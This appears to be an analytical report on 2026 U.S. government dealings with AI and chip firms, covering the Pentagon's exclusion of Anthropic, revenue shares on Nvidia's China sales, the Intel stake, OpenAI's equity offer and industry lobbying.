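| Designation under Section 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

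The Pentagon has one valid exclusion, which is enough to keep Claude out of its own systems. Defense contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere. MeriTalk explained this distinction in April, when the first rulings had already split the same way. Civilian agencies may buy Claude but do not have to.

Officials have not always agreed about how to treat Anthropic. In early September, Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Lutnick made remarks that seemed to suggest otherwise. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as a sign that the administration was not entirely aligned. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The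 need for the best available hacking tool may have outweighed the ban, but the NSA's use of the model is hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own products.

### Effects on Anthropic's business

Most of the evidence on commercial damage comes from declarations by Anthropic executives, which the government did not rebut. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Trade groups told the court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that they faced rebuilding products that contained Claude.

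Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, so by the company's estimate nearly all the lost revenue would have come from other customers.

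Those losses did not reach that scale, at least at first. The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had been in force since the spring, and no one can know how the company would have done without it. But the injunction never covered the exclusion under the 2018 act, so Anthropic was growing even while barred from the Pentagon's own work. The broader threat to its business came from Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government could not defend in court.

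## Revenue shares and government ownership stakes

Officials can use contracts and export controls to open or close a market to a company. Since August 2025, the administration has also asked companies for a share of their revenue or stock in return, and several have agreed. The practice began with chipmakers. Among frontier model developers, OpenAI raised the idea itself.

### Nvidia's and AMD's payments on sales to China

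The U.S. limits chip exports to China because advanced chips could help Chinese companies and the Chinese military build powerful AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within those limits. In April 2025 the administration blocked H20 sales too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

The administration reversed itself that summer. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and the Commerce Department began granting licenses. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20%.

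Nvidia's finance chief said on an earnings call that month that officials expected the 15% payment but had not published a regulation codifying it, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. But Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under those licenses. The government's share would have been about $9 million, and it is unclear whether Nvidia ever paid it.

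In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more capable chip, to vetted Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive again by late 2026, told leaders of two House committees on December 1, 2026 that "President Trump started at 50 percent" (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang said he suggested 15%, Trump decided on 25%, and he accepted. He also said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% on its more advanced Blackwell chips.

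Huang gave this account under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), so it is stronger evidence than most reports of private talks with the president. But it is only one side's recollection, and the committees' Republican chairmen complained of his "inability to recall basic facts". The White House counsel's office had also emailed his lawyers before the interview to urge him to be thoughtful about what he disclosed.

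### What the government's share comes to in dollars

Suppose that Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company at an assumed price of $25,000 each. The quantity is realistic, since ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The two sides would divide the $250 million from the sale as follows.

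| Government's share | Government receives | Nvidia keeps, before its own costs |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Huang's proposal) | $37.5 million | $212.5 million |
| 25% (the agreed rate) | $62.5 million | $187.5 million |
| 50% (Trump's opening demand) | $125 million | $125 million |

The actual payment would differ somewhat because the government collects it as a tariff on the chips' declared value at import, not on the final sale price. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

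Files the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. At the same assumed price, those chips would sell for $14.5 billion and bring the government about $3.6 billion. Actual sales have been far smaller. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

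In the quarter that ended on July 26, shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million. The U.S. government's 25% share was therefore at most about $220 million. Nvidia attributed the low sales to restrictions by the Chinese government, and it took a further $0.4 billion charge for H200s it could not sell.

### Whether the government may charge for an export license

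The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this ban strictly. In 1998 it unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exporters because Congress had based the charge on the value of the cargo instead of the port services each ship used. A 15% share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods, and the government provides no service that costs it 15% of the price.

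The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the June 12 letter to Anthropic, is a separate obstacle because it forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an export license application. Without that ban, an agency could make money by approving exports it should refuse.

In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the 15% deal. The administration could make several arguments for it:

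- The companies agreed to pay, and a tax is something the government imposes. This argument is weak if officials would have refused the license without the payment.
- The 15% was a share of later sales, so it was not a fee for handling an application. That fits a narrow reading of the act, but it would let officials charge any amount for a license as long as they collected the money afterward.
- Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan. If they went straight to China, they were arguably never "exported from any State", and the constitutional ban might not apply.

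For the H200, the administration found a firmer legal basis. Nvidia's licenses require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection before they go to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under a 1962 trade law that lets the president restrict imports for national security. The government therefore collects its 25% when the chips enter the country, and the Constitution does not forbid taxes on imports.

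The tariff is also open to legal challenge. Trump exempted chips imported for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so it falls largely on chips that are only passing through the country. A court that looked at this effect could call it an export tax collected at an earlier stage. The inspection also means that the chips leave for China from an American state, which removes the argument about Taiwan. Even so, a court would be more likely to uphold a published tariff based on a statute than a percentage agreed in conversation.

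Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, had a different objection to the 15% deal: "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." National security justifies controlling a chip only if the chip would give the Chinese military a dangerous advantage, and a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that danger. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve more licenses, although the sums so far have been tiny relative to the federal budget.

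Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers working with American technology and deny the market to Chinese chipmakers. Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", and Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. These arguments support allowing the exports whether or not the government takes a share. The case for the 25% share has to be that taxpayers deserve part of the profit when officials relax a restriction the government created.

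### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the government also became one of the largest shareholders in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. Intel had been the biggest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that set aside more than $52 billion to support U.S. chip manufacturing. The Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.8 billion in grants, payable as it completed stages of its new factories, and up to about $3 billion more to make chips for the military.

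On August 7, Trump called Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, highly conflicted and demanded his removal, amid questions about Tan's investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House on August 11. The board approved a deal on August 22, and Tan kept his job. Intel announced these main terms:

| Term | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Shares | 433.3 million new shares, about 9.9% of the company |
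| Price | $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion in total |
| Payment | $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion from the military chip program |
| Warrant | A five-year right to buy roughly 5% more at $20 a share, but only if Intel no longer owns at least 51% of its contract manufacturing business |
| Control | No board seat, and the government votes with the board except in limited cases |
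| Earlier grants | The government gave up its right to reclaim, or share profits from, the $2.2 billion it had already paid |

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion, or $1.8 billion more than the stated price. The government put in no money beyond what it had already awarded to Intel. Three days later Trump wrote online, "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL".

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, quoted that post against the company when he sued its directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that Intel gave away its stock for money it already had a right to. He cites an Intel executive who called the grant agreement "ironclad" in December 2024, and notes that Intel had earned $850 million that the government had not yet paid. He also objects that the voting agreement lets the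 directors control the government's 9.9% stake, which makes it harder for other shareholders to remove them.

Paisner probably goes too far in claiming that Intel got nothing of value. Intel would have had to finish its factories to receive most of the grants, and Trump had urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act. Under the deal, Intel received cash sooner and the government dropped its conditions on the earlier payments. It is unclear whether those benefits were worth a tenth of the company, and the board had about two weeks to consider this.

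The board also had reason to fear saying no. According to documents prepared for the directors and made public through the lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Primack 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers.

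These documents give Intel's version of what officials told it, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed at the company's request. But Intel prepared the documents for its own directors before there was a lawsuit, so it did not write them to win one. They are some of the best available evidence that the administration used its power over a technology company's funding to obtain something Congress had not required. They also show that officials presented good relations as something the company could get in return.

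Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, which would make the government's stake worth more than $50 billion on paper. Chip stocks in general had also rallied, so the gain does not show that government ownership improved the company.

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration had stakes in roughly 20 companies by June 2026. Besides Intel, they included makers of quantum computers and producers of rare minerals. In December Trump said of a stake in Nvidia, "maybe I should do it". Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious but that Trump had not yet raised it with the company. Nvidia has no CHIPS Act grants for the government to convert into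 shares, but it depends on the administration for its licenses to sell in China.

### OpenAI's offer

In early 2025, Altman first suggested to the administration that the government should own part of the leading AI companies. This was months before the Intel deal and more than a year before officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so the idea did not begin as a response to either event.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI could donate some of its own shares to start it, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. NOTUS reported that talks with officials centered on companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for all households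 (summarized in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

Trump endorsed the general idea on June 5. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make people partners in the companies and lead them to like AI better. According to Axios' *Trump*, people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments.

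The *Financial Times* reported on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. He had raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent, and had also spoken with Senator Bernie Sanders. The proposal was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

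Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculated the value of the offer from OpenAI's most recent funding round, in March, which valued the company at $852 billion:

5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

That would be a very large gift, but divided among about 340 million people, it would be worth around $125 each. A fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would send each person about $5. OpenAI could not provide even that from its profits, since it projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents. The fund would have to sell shares or wait for OpenAI to become profitable.

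A larger fund would depend on the other companies joining, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. Anthropic had said in June that it was not involved in talks with the administration about giving the government equity. However, it had supported a related idea in a paper of its own, which called for investment accounts for everyone, with priority for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

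In July, a person familiar with the talks about the proposal described them to Axios as very preliminary, and the *Financial Times* called them conceptual. The fund had no agreed legal form, and OpenAI had not committed to a date or a number of shares. By December, the stake Trump was discussing in public was the one in Nvidia.

Some of OpenAI's investors doubted its motives. One who had also invested in Anthropic called the proposal a "political move" to win favor with the administration, and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The timing made these doubts understandable, since the report appeared while GPT-5.6 was still restricted to approved partners. But Altman had been making the argument for more than a year, and OpenAI could believe in the policy while also benefiting from it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for gentler treatment in exchange.

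### The Sanders bill

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the order on frontier models, Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and appoint directors.

Sanders and Altman both want a public fund, but for different reasons. Under Altman's plan, companies would voluntarily give up a small share of future profits but keep control. Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. He wrote in *The New York Times* that his bill would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans.

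Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year. Paying 340 million people that amount would take $340 billion, or just under 5% of the fund, each year. But a half stake in the companies would be worth $7 trillion only if they were worth $14 trillion in total, about 16 times OpenAI's valuation in March. Much of the fund's value would therefore have to come from companies much larger than OpenAI or from future growth. The fund would also need steady cash from an industry in which several leading developers lose money.

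The Next Web said the bill was widely considered unlikely to pass. A law that takes half of a company's shares would also face a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, so the courts would have to decide whether a 50% levy in stock is such a taking or a tax, which Congress has broad power to impose.

David Sacks, the former AI czar, objected to government ownership in either form. He blamed AI executives for provoking the demand by predicting mass unemployment, and joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax". More seriously, he wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He feared that a government in control of AI could rewrite history, watch its citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior, and he expected conservatives to be among the targets.

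This is a strong argument against the Sanders bill, which would give whoever runs the government votes and board seats at every major developer, including an administration that Sanders would distrust. The argument is weaker against a 5% stake without votes. Even without owning shares, officials had influenced OpenAI's customer list and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by the end of June. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, so he cannot object to all government power over developers.

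### The regulator as shareholder

Supporters of public ownership argue that it is fair because a few companies may become extremely rich by automating work that other people now do, without those people having a say. Shares would give those workers part of the gain if the companies succeed. According to Quartz, defenders of the administration's existing stakes also argue that a government that subsidizes a company should get a return. That argument supports the Intel deal better than OpenAI's offer, which does not repay any particular grant.

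Trump expected ownership to make AI more popular, and it might. But critics can see that popularity as a danger, because people who expect a dividend may be less willing to support rules that would reduce it.

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, warned against any arrangement that would make the government less inclined to impose or enforce safety rules because they would lower the value of its holdings. If officials delayed OpenAI's next model over a serious flaw and the company's value fell by 10% as a result, a government that owned 5% would lose $4.3 billion on paper. Even if the officials deciding on the delay didn't consider that loss, the president who appointed them might. Primack observed that Trump regularly boasts about Intel's gains.

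The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a larger claim than a 5% stake, and it routinely regulates profitable companies. Some critics of OpenAI's proposal said the government should tax the industry instead. A tax would raise money from AI without making officials investors in particular companies, but the government would still have an interest in their success.

Shares still create a sharper conflict of interest than taxes do. Their price can fall on the day of a regulator's decision, while a loss of tax revenue is spread over years and is hard to trace to any one decision. A tax also applies to every profitable company, whereas a government that owned shares in only some developers would gain when those developers beat their rivals. Altman's plan for equal contributions would reduce that problem among the large companies, but it would not help a new competitor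 whose shares the government did not own.

A financial crisis would add another conflict. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in November 2025 that AI companies might take on too much debt and then demand a rescue. If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a stronger reason to rescue the company. As treasury secretary, Bessent leads the council that is supposed to prevent such a crisis, and he was one of the officials to whom Altman proposed the stake.

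Government ownership could also drive away the companies' foreign customers. The United States has long told its allies not to trust equipment from Huawei because the Chinese company is too close to its government. Quartz pointed out that allies could have the same concern about an American developer if Washington held shares in it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June had already led some European lawmakers to raise that concern.

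Having an independent fund hold the shares, with its own trustees, no voting rights and no contact with regulators, would remove part of the conflict of interest. In the Intel deal, the Commerce Department owns the shares itself. It also administers the CHIPS Act and, through BIS, the export controls on chips made by Intel and its competitors. If it held shares in AI developers too, the same department would test the developers' models through CAISI, decide whether the developers needed export licenses, and profit when the shares rose in value.

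### Whether Congress has to approve

The *Financial Times* and Axios reported that a deal with the AI companies would probably, or at least possibly, need an act of Congress. The comparison with Intel helps explain why, since in that case the administration at least had a statute and a grant program to rely on.

Paisner contends that even this was not enough, because no law authorizes the government to acquire Intel stock and the CHIPS Act does not mention it. The government can answer that the act gives the commerce secretary broad freedom to set the terms of its agreements. The suit began in Delaware state court, and the Commerce Department moved it to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

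The administration would have a weaker legal basis for taking a stake in OpenAI, which had no comparable grant to convert into shares. Some federal departments may accept gifts, so a president could perhaps accept donated stock without Congress. But Altman proposed a permanent fund that would pay citizens, and those payments would require an appropriation by Congress, because the Constitution does not allow the executive branch to spend money from the Treasury without one.

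## Lobbying and companies' own proposals for regulation

Few companies have given the government shares or a cut of their revenue. They more often lobby officials, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes part of that work public. The filings show how hard companies tried to influence the government, but not whether they succeeded. Comparing drafts of a policy with the final text, and companies' requests with what officials did, gives better evidence of that.

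### What a lobbying report records

A company that employs its own lobbyists files a report every quarter. It estimates its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, lists the subjects and bills it lobbied on, and names its lobbyists and the government bodies they contacted. New lobbyists also disclose earlier government jobs.

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. It named seven lobbyists, one of whom had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. They lobbied on subjects including export controls, energy, and the Pentagon's procurement and "acceptable use policy", the center of the company's dispute with Hegseth. The White House was the only executive body Anthropic reported lobbying that quarter. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, when Lutnick sent the June 12 letter, added the Commerce and Treasury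 departments.

In the third quarter of 2025, other AI and chip companies also lobbied the White House and the Commerce, Defense and Justice departments, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic's lobbying that quarter covered, among other subjects, the executive orders on "woke AI" and on exporting American AI.

### What the filings leave out

Companies do not have to divide their lobbying spending by subject or agency, or disclose which side of an issue they took. Anthropic's second-quarter report covers both the weeks when officials were drafting the June 2026 order and the weeks when the company was negotiating the return of its models. The report lists "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" as a subject but does not mention the order, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lobbying concerned it.

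Conversations between executives and officials are a larger gap in lobbying disclosures. Under the law, people count as a company's lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the company. In the first quarter of 2026, Amodei met the defense secretary and exchanged emails with the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Anthropic's disclosure for that quarter listed the dispute as a subject, but it did not include Amodei among its seven lobbyists or the Pentagon among the bodies lobbied.

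A company's lobbying total can also leave out most of what its trade association spends. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct the association's campaign of nearly $10.5 million. The campaign urged lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Unnamed sources told CBS that Teter spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Companies don't have to report the number of such calls, even when a registered lobbyist makes them.

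Some executives also advise the government directly. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) noted that Zuckerberg had joined Huang, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen on a White House advisory council on AI. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, treats these seats as part of the same effort as the lobbying.

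Even the totals are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic uses the lobbying law's definitions, while Nvidia (2026) used a method based on tax law. That method counts some lobbying of state governments but covers fewer federal officials below cabinet rank, so Nvidia's total may omit what it spends on contacting lower-ranking Commerce officials.

Outside lobbying firms also complicate the totals because they file separately for each client, as Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid did when it registered to lobby for Anthropic. A company is supposed to include its payments to these firms in its own total, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. Parts of one corporation can also file separately. Axios put Google's spending for the second quarter of 2026 at $3.57 million, while Issue One put the spending of its parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million.

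### Spending since early 2025

The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Meta | Amazon | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.56 | under 1.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.92 | about 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | about 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
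| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 4.36 | 3.57 | 1.97 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Most of these figures come from Axios' reports on each quarter's filings, starting with Axios (2025) on the first quarter of 2025 and Axios (2025) on the second. The two approximate figures are inferences. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly twice as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, which puts OpenAI's spending in the second quarter of 2025 at about $0.6 million. Anthropic's fourth-quarter figure is its reported 2025 total of $3.1 million minus its spending in the first three quarters. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives a higher figure for that quarter, $1.1 million.

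Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year before (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

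POGO's total is not comparable with the figures in the table. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports. Its growth rates are still useful because they presumably compare totals calculated in the same way.

Anthropic spent more than five times as much on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025. Its spending had already more than doubled by the middle of 2025, before the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its disputes with the administration probably explain some of the later increase. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) described a "scramble to negotiate" after the June 12 letter.

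Meta's total overstates its lobbying on frontier models, since the company also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and energy. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported in January that companies focused on AI still spent much less than the older technology giants. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found the same in April, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just set lobbying records.

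Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the first quarter. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so a single lobbyist may have clients that want different rules.

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, Bloomberg Government found. Some of the companies and groups that lobby on AI want more restrictions on it. Disney and trade groups for the film and music industries, for example, have lobbied for a bill that would make companies liable for unauthorized digital replicas of people.

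### How the June 2026 order changed before Trump signed it

In the spring of 2026, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an order on frontier models. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. By May 21, when Trump was due to sign the order, the administration was describing it as a voluntary collaboration with the companies, many of which planned to send executives to the ceremony, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. Trump called off the signing that day.

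The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's early access from 90 days to at most 30. It also disclaimed mandatory licensing. It is unclear whether that was new, since the May draft was already voluntary and The Philadelphia Inquirer could not establish how much the two versions differed.

The order therefore became less strict in two stages. The more important change, from mandatory to voluntary review, came before the canceled signing. No public account attributes that change to a particular company. Companies knew of the plans and had an obvious reason to object, but some officials also preferred voluntary review.

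There is more evidence about why Trump refused to sign in May. He remarked on the lead over China, and BGR told its clients that Sacks had raised concerns. Sacks could have been speaking for venture capitalists like himself or defending the policy he had made as AI czar, and his concerns would have sounded much the same either way.

It is harder to show that the large developers forced the cut to 30 days. Their executives were ready to attend the signing of the 90-day version, which suggests that they could accept it, though a company under this administration would be reluctant to refuse the president's invitation. Some people in the industry also expected a longer review than the final order contained, which would be less likely if developers had bargained for 30 days.

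OpenAI backed the order and collaborated on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence on government. Anthropic said it wanted more oversight than the order provided. After the June 12 letter, it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, and it was also pressing Congress for new rules.

The companies had access to the officials drafting the order, and the text changed in ways most developers would welcome. This is reasonable evidence of influence, but it does not show that a company's objection caused any particular change. Trump's stated reason about China is enough to explain the second stage.

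Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, welcomed the lighter order's voluntary approach but objected to its vague criteria for choosing models and trusted partners. He warned that these could allow "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration".

### What companies asked for in the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and more than 10,000 people and organizations responded. The large developers published their submissions, so readers can compare their requests with the plan released in July.

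| Request | Who made it | What the Action Plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | Proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but did not override any law |
| Government tests of models for national security risks | Anthropic | Recommended that CAISI work with developers on such tests |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Recommended stronger enforcement and ways to verify where chips are |
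| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | OpenAI and Google | Took no position |
| Faster approval of power plants and data centers | All three | Made this one of its main goals |

OpenAI proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily, including on security, in exchange for an exemption from state rules on frontier models. Anthropic, which did not ask for that exchange, wanted the government to build up its own ability to test models and to set stricter limits on chips such as Nvidia's H20.

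The plan matched many of these requests, and Anthropic pointed out the overlap with its submission. But officials had received 10,000 submissions, so almost any plan would have matched some of them. The administration had also declared its opposition to AI regulation before the companies sent their letters. They may have given the administration details and arguments for a policy it had already chosen.

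The mismatches between what companies wanted and what they got are more informative. The plan left out training on copyrighted works, which mattered a great deal to OpenAI and Google, although Trump said on the day the plan was released that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from. Anthropic got recommendations for stronger export enforcement that summer, but the administration also decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, which Anthropic opposed.

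### The campaign to override state AI laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that want it argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that the strictest large state would in effect set policy for the whole country. Opponents answer that Congress has passed no general AI law, so preemption would remove the states' rules without replacing them.

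Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation because they feared that states would pass conflicting laws, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) noted that federal preemption of state laws was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in 2025.

In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Issue One (2025) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and three other technology companies spent a combined $36 million lobbying on this and many other subjects in the first half of that year. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. An attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill also failed that autumn.

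On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law that would preempt many state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

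A president cannot preempt a state law by executive order, so the companies got less than they had sought from Congress. But the administration was willing to sue states on grounds close to the companies' own and to put states' funding at risk. The order matches a lobbying campaign more closely than any other presidential action in the administration's AI policy, and it came right after Congress refused the same request.

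The match doesn't show who persuaded whom. Sacks, then the AI czar, helped lead the effort and had long argued against state rules, so the companies had no need to win him over. They may have contributed more by keeping the subject in front of Congress and giving officials examples of laws to attack.

The industry was also divided. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban in June 2025, calling it too blunt without a federal standard to replace state laws. That September, Anthropic endorsed a California law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Trump's order therefore helped one group of developers oppose a policy that a main competitor had supported.

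### Why a company might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. A rule that costs every company $10 million a year is a minor expense for one with billions in revenue but may put a small competitor out of business. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, applied this reasoning to AI when he told the *New York Post*, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026). *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, the article that quoted him, reported that some members of Congress suspected the same motive behind Anthropic's campaign for safety rules.

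Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the industry has no need to capture its regulator because big companies are already the "father of the regulations". This is a reasonable concern about the voluntary framework, which officials discussed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before finishing it, but it doesn't describe the June 12 letter well, since Anthropic neither wrote nor wanted that letter.

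A company may also want predictability, and could reasonably prefer a strict rule it can plan around to a loose one that officials change by letter. In June 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a published standard to consult before officials intervened.

The people who run AI companies may believe their products are dangerous. Altman and Amodei warned about the risks of advanced AI before there were any rules to influence. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July petition for tools to slow development, which would have limited their employers' business.

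These motives often lead to the same request, and one executive can have all of them. The details of a proposal and the company's conduct can still help tell them apart.

| Motive | What the company would probably support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Published thresholds, deadlines and a single national rule | Defending officials' discretion when their decisions go its way |
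| Keeping out rivals | Licenses, high fixed costs and limits on open models | Backing exemptions for small developers |
| Concern about risk | Limits that would hold back its own models, and similar restraint before any law requires it | Dropping the idea once it becomes costly |

By these tests, Anthropic's endorsement of the California law is evidence that the company is not trying to shut out start-ups, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its decision not to put Mythos on general sale in April also meant forgoing sales, although the publicity was valuable. Its support for strict chip controls is ambiguous evidence, because the controls may keep dangerous abilities from the Chinese military but also slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

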